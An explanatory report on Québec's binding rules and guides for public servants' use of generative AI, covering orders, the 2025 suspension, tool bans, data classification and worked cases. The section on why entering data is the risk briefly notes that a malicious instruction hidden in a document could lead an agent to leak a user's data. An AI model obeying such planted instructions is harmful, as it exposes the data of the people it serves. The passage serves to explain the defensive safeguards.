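# Québec's rules on generative AI for public servants

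## Who issues the rules and how they bind public servants

Public servants in the Canadian province of Québec may use public generative AI tools only for use cases that their organisation has authorised. They may not enter confidential information into these tools. The organisation is responsible for the use and its consequences.

Québec's ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique ("the ministry"), sets digital and AI rules for the provincial public sector. Its current measures for generative AI date from 5 December 2025 and are in *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) (Measures applicable when using generative artificial intelligence), or "the December 2025 instruction". In this context, a public tool is a consumer version of a generative AI system, free or paid, that staff reach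 over the web outside the organisation, such as online ChatGPT or Copilot Chat. A use case is a described purpose and way of using a system.

The minister signs ministerial orders. The deputy minister, who is also the government's chief information officer (dirigeant principal de l'information), signs application instructions, including the December 2025 instruction. The power to issue these instructions dates from 2021, when an amending act expanded the chief information officer's role towards public bodies. The act also put the officer in charge of information security, digital transformation and government data for the whole administration, according to the explanatory notes from Publications du Québec. A later amendment, in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2024), lets the minister, in certain circumstances, order a public body to remove software from its systems.

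### Which organisations the rules cover

All these powers rest on one statute, the governance act (chapter G-1.03). The explanatory notes to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *An Act respecting the governance and management of the information resources* (2011) describe a framework for government departments and most public bodies, including the education network and the health and social services network. Section 2 lists these public bodies. In an older version of the act, the Gouvernement du Québec's *Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources informationnelles*, the list includes school boards, colleges, universities and the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, the province's automobile insurance board. The rules therefore apply to university administrators and hospital clerks as well as ministry lawyers.

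The December 2025 instruction applies only to public bodies under section 2 of the Gouvernement du Québec's *Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources informationnelles*, so some organisations fall outside it. Under the 2018 version of the act, the National Assembly and the people it appoints are covered only so far as another law provides. Government enterprises form a separate category, including the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec (the public pension fund manager) and the Commission de la construction du Québec. Their obligations under the act are much lighter. They must adopt their own policy that takes the act's objectives into account, according to the notes from Publications du Québec.

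### Act, order, instruction, guide

In descending order of force, the instruments are:

1. The governance act, which the National Assembly passed and which gives the minister and the chief information officer their powers.
2. Ministerial orders (arrêtés). Under section 21 of the act the minister can set policy directions on the principles or practices that public bodies must apply in managing information resources.
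3. Application instructions (indications d'application). An application instruction is a written instruction on carrying out activities, discharging responsibilities or applying measures in information resources. The act obliges public bodies to comply with it. The chief information officer issues it under section 7.
4. Guides. Article 22 of the December 2025 instruction lets the ministry offer guides, and update them, to support public bodies in carrying the instruction out.

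The line between the last two is less clear in practice. The main guide, the ministry's *Guide d’application des mesures applicables lors de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) (Guide to applying the measures for the use of generative AI, or the application guide), mixes duties with recommendations, sometimes inconsistently. One table marks four safeguards as mandatory: human validation before critical actions, an emergency stop, real-time tracking of a system's decisions, and a record of human interventions. A few pages later, the first three appear among the recommendations. In such cases, a public body has to consult the rules higher on the list. The minister's current principles require mechanisms for validating, intervening in or stopping what an AI system does, but mention validation steps, emergency stops and real-time tracking only as examples of how a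 body might show that it complies.

However, article 3 of the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-01 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) (Order 2024-01 of the Minister of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology) requires a public body to implement any government framework on the use of AI and any recommendation that the minister or the chief information officer makes to it about an AI project. It is less clear whether a general guide counts as a "framework". The ministry presents its application guide as a practical framework (cadre pratique), but article 22 treats guides as support, so their recommendations are probably not binding.

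The newest guide is the ministry's *Guide sur l’utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle agentique* (2026) (Guide to the responsible use of agentic AI), which deals with systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It states that it does not replace the existing frameworks.

### From the organisation to the employee

An application instruction binds the organisation. The ministry marked the December 2025 instruction for restricted circulation, although the text is on the government's website. The instruction contains no penalty for individual employees and applies to them through rules that their employer must make.

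Article 17 requires each public body to adopt internal guidelines that tell staff, at a minimum, which uses of generative AI systems are allowed, restricted or prohibited. For public tools, article 18 also requires the body to identify the tools it authorises and define when staff may use them. Any other use is forbidden. Under article 19, the body's internal rules must bar staff from using confidential information in a public tool, so an employee who pastes a confidential file into ChatGPT breaks the employer's rules.

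Staff therefore may not use generative AI if their organisation has not authorised it. The rules for the same task can also differ between organisations, since the application guide confirms that a public body may ban public tools altogether at any time. Public bodies had up to six months, until early June 2026, to phase in the instruction's measures. The chief information officer can exempt a body because of its particular situation.

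Ministries and public bodies follow the ministry's directives and may issue more precise ones, according to *Utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) (Responsible use of generative AI), a fact sheet from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency. The fact sheet therefore advises readers to look up their own organisation's directives. The Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale, which oversees government communications, has issued its own, setting out permitted and forbidden uses of generative AI in that field.

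### The rules made before 2025

The ministry's *Mesures minimales de sécurité au regard des données* (2023) (Minimum security measures for data when using technology solutions) is the first relevant text, though it does not mention AI. It took effect on 1 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. This application instruction, number IA-SI-2023-001-OP, requires public bodies to give people access only to the data they need for their work, and to review access rights at least once a year. For confidential data, public bodies must also collect no more than they need, destroy the data once it has served its purpose (unless the law requires otherwise), log actions such as downloading and printing, and give the relevant staff principles of conduct for extracting and passing on such data. They must also favour anonymised data over identifiable data, and invented data over real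 data in IT projects.

This instruction covers "technology solutions" of every kind, so it would apply to an AI system as it does to a payroll system. But public servants must work out for themselves that typing a client's details into a chatbot is a way of passing data on. The ministry still lists this instruction as related to the December 2025 one.

Order 2024-01, of 28 February 2024, was about finding out what public bodies were doing. It requires each of them to declare to the chief information officer every information asset, project or other initiative that involves using AI. The declaration must cover:

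- what the AI application does, with its characteristics and capabilities
- the objectives, the context of use and the reasons for it
- the intended clientele, where there is one
- the nature of the data
- estimated costs and expected benefits, where they apply
- anything else the chief information officer considers necessary

The first deadline was 15 June 2024, and bodies must meet the duty again by that date every year. The duty also covers systems that a body already had when the minister signed the order. La Financière agricole du Québec, the province's farm finance agency, has a form for meeting this duty, with a menu for the intended clientele that ranges from citizens to suppliers. The ministry's *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025) (Key Measures 2024–2026), an action plan for its AI strategy, draws on the 2024 collection for examples of what AI could do, including managing hospital flows,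 spotting pupils in difficulty and redacting documents.

Four months later, the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) (Order 2024-02), dated 27 June 2024, adopted the Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle par les organismes publics (the Statement of Principles). The Statement covers every kind of AI, generative or not, and applies even when a public body relies on outside suppliers. The original ten principles were respect for people and the rule of law; inclusion and equity; reliability and robustness; security; efficiency, effectiveness and relevance; sustainability; transparency; explainability; responsibility; and competence. Each comes with an example of how a body might justify its compliance, such as a written opinion from its information security staff. The order also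 provides that compliance with the Statement can be verified under section 22.2 of the act.

The ministry also wrote the Guide des bonnes pratiques pour une utilisation de l'IA générative dans l'administration publique (Guide to good practice in using generative AI in public administration). It was in circulation by 24 April 2025, when the ministry's *Foire aux questions* (2025) (Frequently asked questions) on that spring's suspension of generative AI assistants recommended it. According to the Key Measures, its practices can reduce risks such as leaks of confidential data, biased or harmful output that leads to bad decisions, and code with security flaws. The good practice guide is not itself binding, but the application guide refers public bodies to it as a basis for their internal rules on public tools.

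### The Statement of Principles after December 2025

On 3 December 2025, two days before the new instruction, the minister replaced the whole annex that contains the Statement. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Order 2025-02, 2025) keeps the 2024 order in force and raises the number of principles to twelve.

The most important change is to responsibility. The 2024 principle stated only that using AI systems "entails a responsibility" (translation), notably for their proper functioning, without naming who bore it. The new wording makes public bodies "entirely responsible" (translation) for the decisions, actions and impacts that AI systems generate, even when those systems operate autonomously, and requires clear and traceable ways of accounting for them. Human supervision, previously half a sentence under responsibility,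 is now a separate principle. It is aimed particularly at systems with some autonomy and requires people to keep an active part in supervision and decisions.

The other new principle, digital sovereignty, requires public bodies to try to become less dependent on foreign suppliers and to keep as much control as possible over models, data and infrastructure. Where possible, they must favour Québec or other Canadian suppliers that host their systems in Québec. This is in tension with the permission to use ChatGPT and Copilot, both products of American companies, though the words "where possible" seem to reconcile the two.

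The transparency requirement got weaker, at least on paper. Under the 2024 text, public bodies had to tell citizens and businesses about the nature and scope of AI systems and when they were used. Now they have to tell people clearly that they use such systems, and a fairly general notice might be enough. The accompanying example became broader, changing from AI-generated services to government communications with AI-generated content. Most of the other changes are small: encouragement to choose specialised systems where a task needs high precision, a mention of open models as easier to explain, and fuller examples. The principles on inclusion and sustainability did not change.

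### The union's opinion on order 2024-01

In April 2024, the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec (SFPQ), a public servants' union with about 43,000 members, sent the ministry an unsolicited opinion titled *Considérations sur l’arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Considerations on order 2024-01). The union welcomed the compulsory declarations as a step in the right direction. It had long struggled to learn about digital projects from ministries and to measure how much AI work they contracted out. It considered the government's public table of IT projects incomplete, full of jargon and limited to costs and deadlines.

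The union's main criticism was that the declarations went to the chief information officer and not to the public. This had some force, because the order does not require publication. Yet when the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) announced the order, it presented the declarations as a response to a recommendation from the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council, for a public register of AI systems. The ministry has since partly addressed the criticism with an open dataset, *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration* (2024), dated 8 November. The union had asked for more: the full declarations, plans for realising each project's benefits, details of subcontracting, an analysis of risks and effects, and source code.

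The December 2025 instruction later addressed the union's concern about risk in a different way, by requiring public bodies to analyse the risks of every generative AI system they use. The analysis stays internal and is not part of the annual declaration. The SFPQ also wanted digital services always to complement other ways of reaching the government. The Statement of Principles requires only that AI systems avoid causing a digital divide, which does not guarantee anyone service in person or by telephone.

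Other requests have had no visible effect on the rules. The union wanted declarations twice a year and the same duties for state enterprises as for public bodies, but neither change appears in the revised Statement or the December 2025 instruction. It also proposed regular meetings with the unions about skills and jobs, and an observatory of unions, independent experts and users of public services to monitor the introduction of AI. The Key Measures include further study of how AI will affect public service occupations, but give the unions no part in it. The application guide lists human resources, legal services and finance among the departments that should sit on an organisation's AI committees, but does not include staff representatives.

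## The 2025 suspension and the move to conditional permission

Until early 2025, the ministry's AI rules required public bodies to declare their projects and follow a set of principles, but did not stop anyone from starting one. That changed on 13 March 2025, when the chief information officer, Stéphane Le Bouyonnec, signed the ministry's *Suspension de l'utilisation des assistants virtuels s'appuyant sur l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Suspension of the use of virtual assistants based on generative artificial intelligence, 2025), or "the suspension". It took effect the same day and lasted almost nine months.

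### What the suspension halted

Article 8 required public bodies to pause integrating, experimenting with, deploying and buying licences for generative AI assistants. The ministry defined an assistant as a generative AI system that communicates in natural language, mainly to help with specific tasks or hold a conversation. A project that used AI to read medical scans, for example, could continue, but a chatbot project had to stop even if it needed no extra money.

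The ministry had been running what it called a strategy of controlled experimentation, and it cited three kinds of risk from the first phase:

- information security, such as data leaving the public body
- privacy, such as assistants retaining confidential information
- ethics, such as biased results, and rules on transparency and responsibility that were still "embryonic" (translation)

Article 6 also gave a financial reason, warning that these projects could put pressure on budgets without any assured return. In its Frequently asked questions of 24 April 2025 (the FAQ), the ministry explained that it was already doing the groundwork and did not want every public body to repeat it at its own expense. In a second phase, several public bodies would help study the risks further and look for beneficial uses.

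It is hard to tell how much analysis lay behind the decision. On 25 March 2025, someone filed an access request for any impact or risk analysis the ministry had carried out or commissioned in connection with its AI measures that year. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2025) replied on 23 April that it held no such document. The first phase presumably left some written findings, so the ministry may have read the request narrowly.

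The suspension was to last until the ministry communicated the conclusions of its experiment to the information officers, the officials in charge of information resources across the public bodies. The ministry set no deadline for doing so. It remained open to AI in general. Five days after the suspension, it held an online event on the theme of propelling the government into the age of AI, which included talks on generative AI. More than 2,000 people attended, according to a release from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2025).

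### Occasional use of ChatGPT and Copilot

In the FAQ, the ministry explained that the suspension did not cover individual employees' occasional use of free public tools such as ChatGPT, as long as their employer let them access these tools. It strongly recommended making these employees aware of the risks, but did not require it. The suspension did cover paid subscriptions to assistants. A public servant could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was off limits altogether, because both the title and the first words of article 8 refer to suspending the "use" of assistants.

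The first version of the FAQ, dated 18 March, which the ministry released in answer to the access request, exempted "personal" use (translation). In April the ministry changed the word to "occasional" (translation). The new word makes it clearer that work tasks could qualify, but the ministry did not define how frequent "occasional" use could be.

Somewhat oddly, staff could keep using the tools their employer controlled least, while a licensed assistant with a negotiated contract had to wait. Yet data can leave the organisation at least as easily through free ChatGPT. The governance act, which deals with how public bodies manage information resources, probably explains this. According to the FAQ, public bodies had to interpret the suspension as applying to their projects to deploy assistants, and an employee who types a question into a website is not running a project. The suspension also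 did not affect university research, because the act excludes research and technological development projects that professors, students and research staff carry out within a university.

### How much the exceptions left of the ban

Article 9 of the suspension exempted any assistant that met one of five criteria:

1. It was part of the ministry's own experiment.
2. The chief information officer had recommended the project's business case under the government's rules for IT projects.
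3. The public body deployed it through a "structured approach" (translation) to improve services to citizens or become more efficient.
4. It was already running before 13 March 2025, the responsible information security unit had approved it, and the body had completed a privacy impact assessment where the law required one.
5. The chief information officer authorised it after that date, at the public body's request.

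The third exception is by far the widest. Almost any project can claim to improve services or efficiency, so the strength of the ban depended on what counted as a structured approach. The FAQ required a public body to demonstrate that it applied the Statement of Principles, and in particular that it had:

- assessed the organisational and privacy risks and put suitable safeguards in place
- obtained a favourable written opinion from its information security unit
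- set up ways to ensure the quality of the data, such as classifying it
- explained the expected benefits in a file or note to its information officer
- arranged training for the employees concerned
- declared the project in the annual collection on AI under order 2024-01

None of these steps required the ministry's approval. The security opinion came from the body's own unit, and the note went to its own information officer. When an information security manager at a cégep (a public college) asked for a template for documenting a structured approach, the ministry emailed back nearly the same list. The only real difference was that the college had to notify the ministry's AI unit, though it did not need permission, whereas the FAQ called for a declaration in the annual collection.

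Because of the exceptions, the suspension did little to restrict large bodies that had their paperwork in order. It stopped informal trials and quick licence purchases, and probably most projects at small bodies that had not classified their data and had few security staff. In this sense, conditional permission began in March 2025, nine months before the ministry adopted it as the general rule. Several of the FAQ's conditions (risk analysis, data classification, training) became duties in the December 2025 instruction.

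The FAQ was stricter about assistants already in place without the proper checks. Public bodies had to immediately suspend all related activity until they had at least a security authorisation and, if the law required it, a privacy impact assessment.

Unlike the March version, it also covered assistants that a supplier adds to software the organisation already uses, for example in an update. In such cases, the public body had to block access temporarily, by switching off the feature if possible. If that was technically impossible, it had to forbid staff to use the feature in the meantime. The organisation again made the final decision itself, and access could resume after favourable opinions from the information security unit and from the person responsible for protecting personal information, who could demand a privacy impact assessment first.

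### The bans on DeepSeek and on Teams voice and face profiles

The ministry went further with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Also on 13 March 2025, the government's chief of information security, Yvan Fournier, signed the ministry's *Interdictions d'utilisation au regard des assistants virtuels DeepSeek* (2025) (Prohibitions on the use of DeepSeek virtual assistants), which covers assistants from DeepSeek and any entity linked to it. Public bodies must forbid staff to use these assistants at work, whether through an app, a website or any other route. They must also forbid staff to download or use the source code. This seems to rule out running a copy on the organisation's own servers, even though such a copy need not send any data to the company.

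The DeepSeek ban takes precedence over the suspension, so neither the structured approach nor the tolerance for occasional use permitted the use of DeepSeek. Public bodies must also take the steps needed to apply the measures to the service providers concerned. Only the chief information officer can exempt a body, on the recommendation of the chief of information security.

On 18 July 2025, the ministry followed with a narrower ban, *Interdiction d'utilisation de la fonctionnalité « Inscription vocale et faciale »* (2025) (Prohibition on using the "voice and face enrolment" feature). The feature, part of Microsoft Teams, creates a profile of a person's voice and face. To protect biometric data, public bodies must block it for all staff, and had to turn it off without delay if it was already active. This ban has no exemption clause. The December 2025 instruction repealed neither ban and lists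 both as related instructions.

### What the ministry published of its experiment

The suspension was supposed to last until the ministry had conclusions from its experiment. The ministry has published results from at least one part of that experiment, a trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains computer code. The ministry's *Résultats et constats de la phase 2* (Phase 2 results and findings, 2025) describes the trial as part of the government-wide experiment and states that the results inform both the ministry's thinking and the government's. The ministry was the trial's only participant and partnered with Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

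The trial ran from 27 March to 9 July 2025, entirely during the suspension, with 30 participants in six teams that mostly developed software. The ministry's digital centre of excellence surveyed them three times, interviewed 25 of them, and collected examples from their logbooks. Four tasks were also timed or tested with and without the tool:

| Task | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
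| Converting eight code notebooks to another language | 63 h 40 min | 11 h 25 min |
| Creating a unit test (average) | 2 h 20 min | 52 min |
| Writing three pages of documentation | 4 h | 35 min |
| Understanding a file of code | 45% understood in 30 min | 80% understood in 20 min |

These are large gains, but they come from a handful of tasks, and the description of the first task suggests that the figure without Copilot was partly an estimate. Participants were also well disposed to the tool, as about 73% had used AI before and 96% viewed its introduction positively. In the surveys, 92% felt that it saved time. Their trust was more moderate, with 44% mostly trusting it and 48% trusting it moderately. All of them reviewed or changed its code before using it, and some admitted that they did not always fully understand what they produced with it.

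The result most relevant to the suspension is that most participants would turn to other generative AI tools if they lost Copilot. Of the participants, 32% would continue with tools they already used, 40% would actively look for a replacement, 16% would try a few alternatives, and 12% would wait for the ministry to offer something else. The ministry noted that the alternatives could be less secure. A few dozen keen programmers do not represent the whole public service, but the finding suggests that withholding approved tools may push staff towards unapproved ones.

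The trial gives much less information about the risks that had justified the suspension. It measured productivity, code quality and well-being, but did not test whether assistants leak data, retain it or produce biased decisions about citizens. The ministry recommended reserving the tool for work that does not require high security privileges, and suggested looking into a locally installed model that would protect data better.

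### The repeal in December 2025

Article 25 of the December 2025 instruction repeals the suspension in a single sentence. It does not mention the experiment, so the text does not show whether the ministry had reached the conclusions it was waiting for or had decided that permanent rules were better than a pause. The reason made no legal difference, because the chief information officer had issued the suspension and could withdraw it.

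The repeal took effect immediately, on 5 December, but public bodies had up to six months to phase in the new measures. During that time, a body could resume buying licences before it had finished writing its own rules for staff. Privacy law and the Statement of Principles still applied, but on paper this was the most permissive period since the suspension began.

The chief information officer's power to make exceptions also changed. Under the suspension, the officer could authorise a public body to go ahead with an assistant. Under article 24 of the new instruction, the officer can exempt a body from some or all of the safeguards, on conditions that the officer sets. The article requires a "particular situation" (translation) but does not define the term, and it does not require the officer to publish exemptions.

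### The three pilots of 2024

Most of the press coverage came later and dealt with other projects. On 29 February 2024, the day after signing order 2024-01, the minister at the time, Éric Caire, announced three pilots. Two would automate checking invoices for professional services and enrolling public servants in group insurance. The third was a generative AI chatbot for Données Québec, the open data portal. On 25 July 2026, The Canadian Press reported in an article that L'Écho de Laval carried that all three had had problems and that the government had dropped plans for a chatbot on its main website, Quebec.ca.

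The report drew on an internal memo of 22 November 2024, which the ministry had released with redactions in *Demande d'accès aux documents* (Request for access to documents, 2026). The two automation pilots used Power Automate, a Microsoft tool for simple workflows. The teams struggled to get access to data, security restrictions disabled some functions, and there was too little in-house expertise to find alternatives. Reading PDF documents required an expensive add-on. At least one of the processes was too inefficient to be worth automating as it stood.

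The chatbot was meant to help people navigate about 1,400 datasets. In tests between March and August 2024, it had trouble with conversational flow and complex requests, made errors and replied slowly. In early autumn, the ministry decided not to launch it. The memo also cites suppliers' restrictive terms, which kept the team from using private language models and the processors it needed. The ministry still planned to launch a chatbot on Quebec.ca in December 2026.

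None of these documents connects the three pilots with the experiment behind the suspension, although the same centre of excellence ran the pilots and the Copilot trial. Two of the pilots were ordinary workflow automation. The third, a chatbot, is more relevant, but it was for the public, and it failed more because of quality problems than confidentiality problems.

In August 2026 Jonathan Kelly, the assistant deputy minister for partnerships and AI, gave the ministry's side in another Canadian Press article, L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (The Québec state is getting active on AI, a senior official maintains). He said that a 2024 experiment had shown too high an error rate and that the technology was not mature enough for citizens. The description fits the Données Québec chatbot, though the article does not name it. The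 government has therefore chosen to deploy assistants internally first. Kelly gave the example of a call centre employee using one to find answers faster while a citizen is on the line. There is no timetable for opening such tools to the public, and each public body will decide when to do so.

### More projects, before and after the repeal

Kelly also said that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects by June 2026. A year earlier, 83 bodies had declared 258 projects, up from 168 projects in 65 bodies in October 2024, according to *AI projects speeding up across Quebec's public agencies*, a Canadian Press report published by CTV News in February 2026. The counts include all kinds of AI, from medical imaging to forecasting. Assistants and conversational agents made up 68 of the 258 projects.

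The ministry told The Canadian Press that stronger guidelines had made public bodies more confident, and pointed to the measures of December 2025. Those measures may have contributed to the increase between June 2025 and June 2026, but they cannot explain the earlier increase, which had already happened by June 2025, three months after the suspension began. The number of projects per body fell slightly over that year, from about 3.1 to 2.8, so the growth came from more bodies declaring projects. Some of those bodies may have had projects earlier without declaring them.

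### The change of government in 2026

In July 2026 the minister then responsible, France-Élaine Duranceau, announced a five-year agreement with Alberta to share knowledge about AI in public administration. The agreement involves no money, as Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) reported in *Quebec and Alberta announce plan to work together to deploy AI in government*.

Duranceau's government left office that autumn. On 21 October, the new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, appointed Anne Nguyen minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital technology, a post listed in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres* (Cabinet). He had praised her expertise in AI during the election campaign, according to local radio station CIME's report *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026) (Anne Nguyen takes on two ministries). The appointment did not in itself change the rules for public servants.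 The December 2025 instruction has no expiry date, so it still binds public bodies under the new government until a chief information officer amends or repeals it.

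## What staff may enter into which tool

The new government is dismantling the ministry itself, as Boudreau (2026) reported in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (The PQ is dismantling the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology). The ministry's rules still apply, so a public servant who wants to paste a text into a chatbot has three things to check:

1. What kind of tool is it?
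2. How is the information classified?
3. Has the organisation authorised this use case?

The ministry does not present these questions as a test in this form, but they follow from the December 2025 instruction and the application guide. A wrong answer to any of them rules out the use.

### Which tools count as public

A footnote to article 18 of the instruction defines a public system as any consumer ("grand public") version of a generative AI system, free or paid, that is accessible over the web outside the organisation and that the organisation does not prohibit.

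Whether a tool is public therefore doesn't depend on whether the user pays for it. An employee with a personal ChatGPT subscription is using a public tool. So is one who uses Copilot Chat, even through a work account, because the definition names Copilot Chat and makes no exception for work accounts. It is easy to miss that payment doesn't matter, because the ministry's April 2025 FAQ exempted only free versions from the suspension.

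Read literally, the end of the definition means that a tool stops being "public" once the organisation bans it, so the articles on public tools no longer apply to it. This makes little practical difference, because staff may not use a banned tool anyway.

Licences that an organisation buys for its staff are harder to classify. The instruction contrasts public systems with "private secure" ones (translation) but does not define the latter. The ministry's application guide mostly uses the term "closed-circuit system" and distinguishes sovereign from governmental ones. A sovereign system is presumably one that a supplier runs under suitable data protection law, and a governmental system one that the state controls. A body that buys the business version of a commercial chatbot has to work out which category the tool falls into, and the answer will depend largely on the contract. For closed-circuit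 systems, the guide recommends contractual and technical measures that match the data's classification, with guarantees about how the supplier uses and keeps the data and that training will not expose it.

### What articles 18 to 20 require

Under articles 18 and 19 of the instruction, staff may use only the public tools that their employer has authorised, only for the authorised use cases, and never with confidential information. They therefore may not use a public tool for a task that their employer's rules do not mention.

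Article 20 requires the body to give private secure systems priority over public ones, to protect the confidentiality and integrity of its data. It does not ban public systems, so a small body with no private system can presumably still authorise ChatGPT for harmless tasks.

The application guide gives two ways to comply with the rules on public tools: an outright ban, or an internal directive that limits them to specific types of use. It also says it is essential to designate a unit that keeps the rules up to date as the technology changes.

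A public body's internal guidelines must cover every generative AI system, including closed-circuit ones. An employee with access to a secure assistant may therefore use it only for authorised purposes.

### Why entering data is the risk

The application guide warns public bodies that data entered into a public tool may be used to train or improve the models. The supplier may also keep the data, a risk the ministry cited when it suspended assistants. Either way, an outside company holds a copy that the public body does not control and can hardly destroy when the 2023 data security instruction requires that.

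Tools that can act can also take in data that nobody has typed. The ministry's guide to agentic AI distinguishes an assistant, which helps a person find, summarise or produce information, from an agent, which can plan steps, consult sources, use other tools and carry out some actions within set limits. An agent connected to a mailbox may read far more than its user meant to share, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document may lead it to pass data on. The guide therefore calls on public bodies to limit an agent's data, access, tools and permitted actions to what is strictly necessary. It recommends that the first pilots be internal, reversible and low in sensitivity.

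The same guide requires human supervision when an agent uses personal or confidential information. This is puzzling because the guide's subtitle limits it to public agentic tools, which should not contain confidential information. The guide does not replace the existing frameworks, so article 19 still applies to any agent that is a public tool.

### The classification matrix

The labels come from a classification model that the minister addressed in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-05 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) (Order 2024-05), dated 12 December 2024. The ministry's *Modèle de classification de sécurité des données numériques gouvernementales* (2024) (Security classification model for government digital data) describes eight labels. The "Protected" labels are for data about people, businesses and other entities such as associations, and the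 "Classified" labels are for data about the management and security of the state. Each label depends on how much harm a compromise of the data could cause. Most organisations need only five labels because Protected C, Secret and Top secret apply to very little data.

The application guide groups the labels into tiers and matches them to types of system:

| Labels | Possible harm | Examples | Public tool | Sovereign closed-circuit system | Governmental closed-circuit system |
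|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | None or very low | Press releases, annual reports, bus timetables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected A; Restricted distribution | Low | A person's name and address; draft reports, minutes of meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protected B; Confidential | Moderate | Health and tax records; legal opinions, documents for a minister | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protected C; Secret; Top secret | High or very high | Witness protection data; police investigation methods | No | No | Yes |

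A "yes" means only that the classification does not stand in the way. The organisation must still have authorised the use case.

The application guide gives these rules twice, and the first version is confusing on the top tier. Under section 1.2, Protected C data is forbidden in all public and closed-circuit systems but "compulsory" (translation) in governmental closed-circuit systems, which are also closed-circuit systems. Read literally, this would both forbid and require the same thing. Section 2.2 states clearly that if a body uses such data with generative AI, it must use a governmental closed-circuit system. Section 1.2 also lists the rules among its recommendations, while section 2.2 lists them among the things a body must ensure. It makes sense to follow section 2.2 on both points.

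The matrix appears only in the guide. The instruction requires a body to classify the data before deploying a system, and to limit the system's access to data that is authorised and necessary for each use case. Its only rule for public tools is the ban on confidential information, a term it does not define. The term must be wider than the label "Confidential", which covers only data about the state, because otherwise article 19 would allow a patient's medical record, which is Protected B, into ChatGPT. The ban less clearly covers the minutes of a routine internal meeting, but the guide keeps those out of public tools as well, because minutes normally fall under Restricted distribution.

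### Where the data should be hosted

The preference for local hosting comes in three versions. The strictest is the digital sovereignty principle in the ministry's Statement of Principles (2025), which favours hosting in Québec. The other two are looser:

- Article 9 of the instruction, which applies when the data includes confidential information, also accepts hosting elsewhere in Canada.
- The application guide accepts Québec or any jurisdiction whose data protection law is at least equivalent, and requires a body to justify and document any exception.

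The guide's version would allow a European data centre, for example, if European law meets the standard. But the guide ranks below the Statement and the instruction, so a body that can find a suitable system hosted in Québec should choose that system. Neither the Statement nor the instruction bans foreign hosting, because both include the words "where possible".

For more sensitive data, the Statement's example has public bodies give priority to data centres under state control or justify why they cannot. The guide recommends hosting systems on the organisation's own secure servers where this is technically and financially possible. These preferences affect staff indirectly, through the closed-circuit systems their employer can offer.

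### The guide's table of uses

On its last page, the application guide shows what an organisation's rules for public tools might look like:

| Use | In a public tool | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting non-sensitive content | Permitted | No confidential or strategic information |
| Rewording, translating, correcting | Permitted | Public or unclassified text only |
| Help with programming | Permitted | Anonymised code, with no personal or strategic data |
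| Automating tasks in approved tools | Permitted | Only cloud tools that the organisation has validated |
| Generating public documents | Permitted | No internal or confidential information |
| Passing on confidential information | Forbidden | Absolute ban |
| Processing sensitive or strategic data | Forbidden | Absolute ban |
| Automated decisions without human supervision | Forbidden | A person must supervise any decision that affects a citizen |
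| Retraining the model on unvalidated output | Forbidden | May amplify biases or errors |

The table is an example, and its "permitted" rows do not authorise any use. An employee may translate a public text with ChatGPT only if the employer has adopted a rule allowing it. Some rows also fit public tools poorly. A cloud tool that the organisation has validated seems more like a private system, and few office workers can retrain a model.

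### Four worked cases

A communications officer may use ChatGPT to shorten a press release that is already on the ministry's website, if the employer has authorised ChatGPT for this purpose. Press releases are among the ministry's examples of unclassified data, and the table of uses permits rewording public text. This might not be allowed before publication, because draft reports awaiting publication fall under Restricted distribution and an unpublished release probably does too. The label can change with time, and a question-and-answer document from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique gives the example of a financial report that is confidential until it is published.

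Staff may not enter a Protected A memo, such as one containing a client's name and home address, into any public tool, even to summarise it. They may use either kind of closed-circuit system if the organisation has authorised it for summarising such documents. Deleting the name and address does not necessarily make the memo acceptable for a public tool, because what remains may still be an internal project document, which is Restricted distribution and subject to the same limits. The name and work contact details of a public body's employee are unclassified, so a colleague's name alone would not make the memo Protected A.

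A letter from a citizen normally includes a name and contact details, which make it Protected A. If it mentions an illness, income or a social insurance number, it is Protected B. The employee therefore may not paste it into Copilot Chat and ask for a reply. If the employer allows drafting of non-sensitive content, the employee could ask for a general template, such as a letter explaining how to request a review, and add the details by hand. The request must not include facts from the letter that could identify its author. An authorised closed-circuit system could handle the letter itself, unless the letter contains something like data on a victim of domestic violence, which is Protected C and requires a governmental system.

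The table of uses expressly permits debugging anonymised code, but removing people's names is not enough. The ministry lists technical details of information systems, such as IP addresses and access codes, as examples of Confidential data, and programmers often leave these in configuration files. It also lists "technological documents" (translation) as an example of Restricted distribution, a label that would keep them out of public tools. A programmer can probably comply with both the table and the labels by pasting in a short, generic extract rather than a whole internal system. ChatGPT may still be the wrong tool, because Article 16 of the instruction requires public bodies to favour specialised models where they are available and economically viable, and the Statement of Principles gives a programming assistant as an example. The ban on DeepSeek applies even if the code is harmless.

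### What the employee has to judge

The cases are easy to resolve when a document has the right label, but many texts have none, including most of what people type into a chat window from memory. The ministry's description of the labels warns that its examples may not suit every organisation. Employees can replace a label with a lower one, but they are asked to justify the change.

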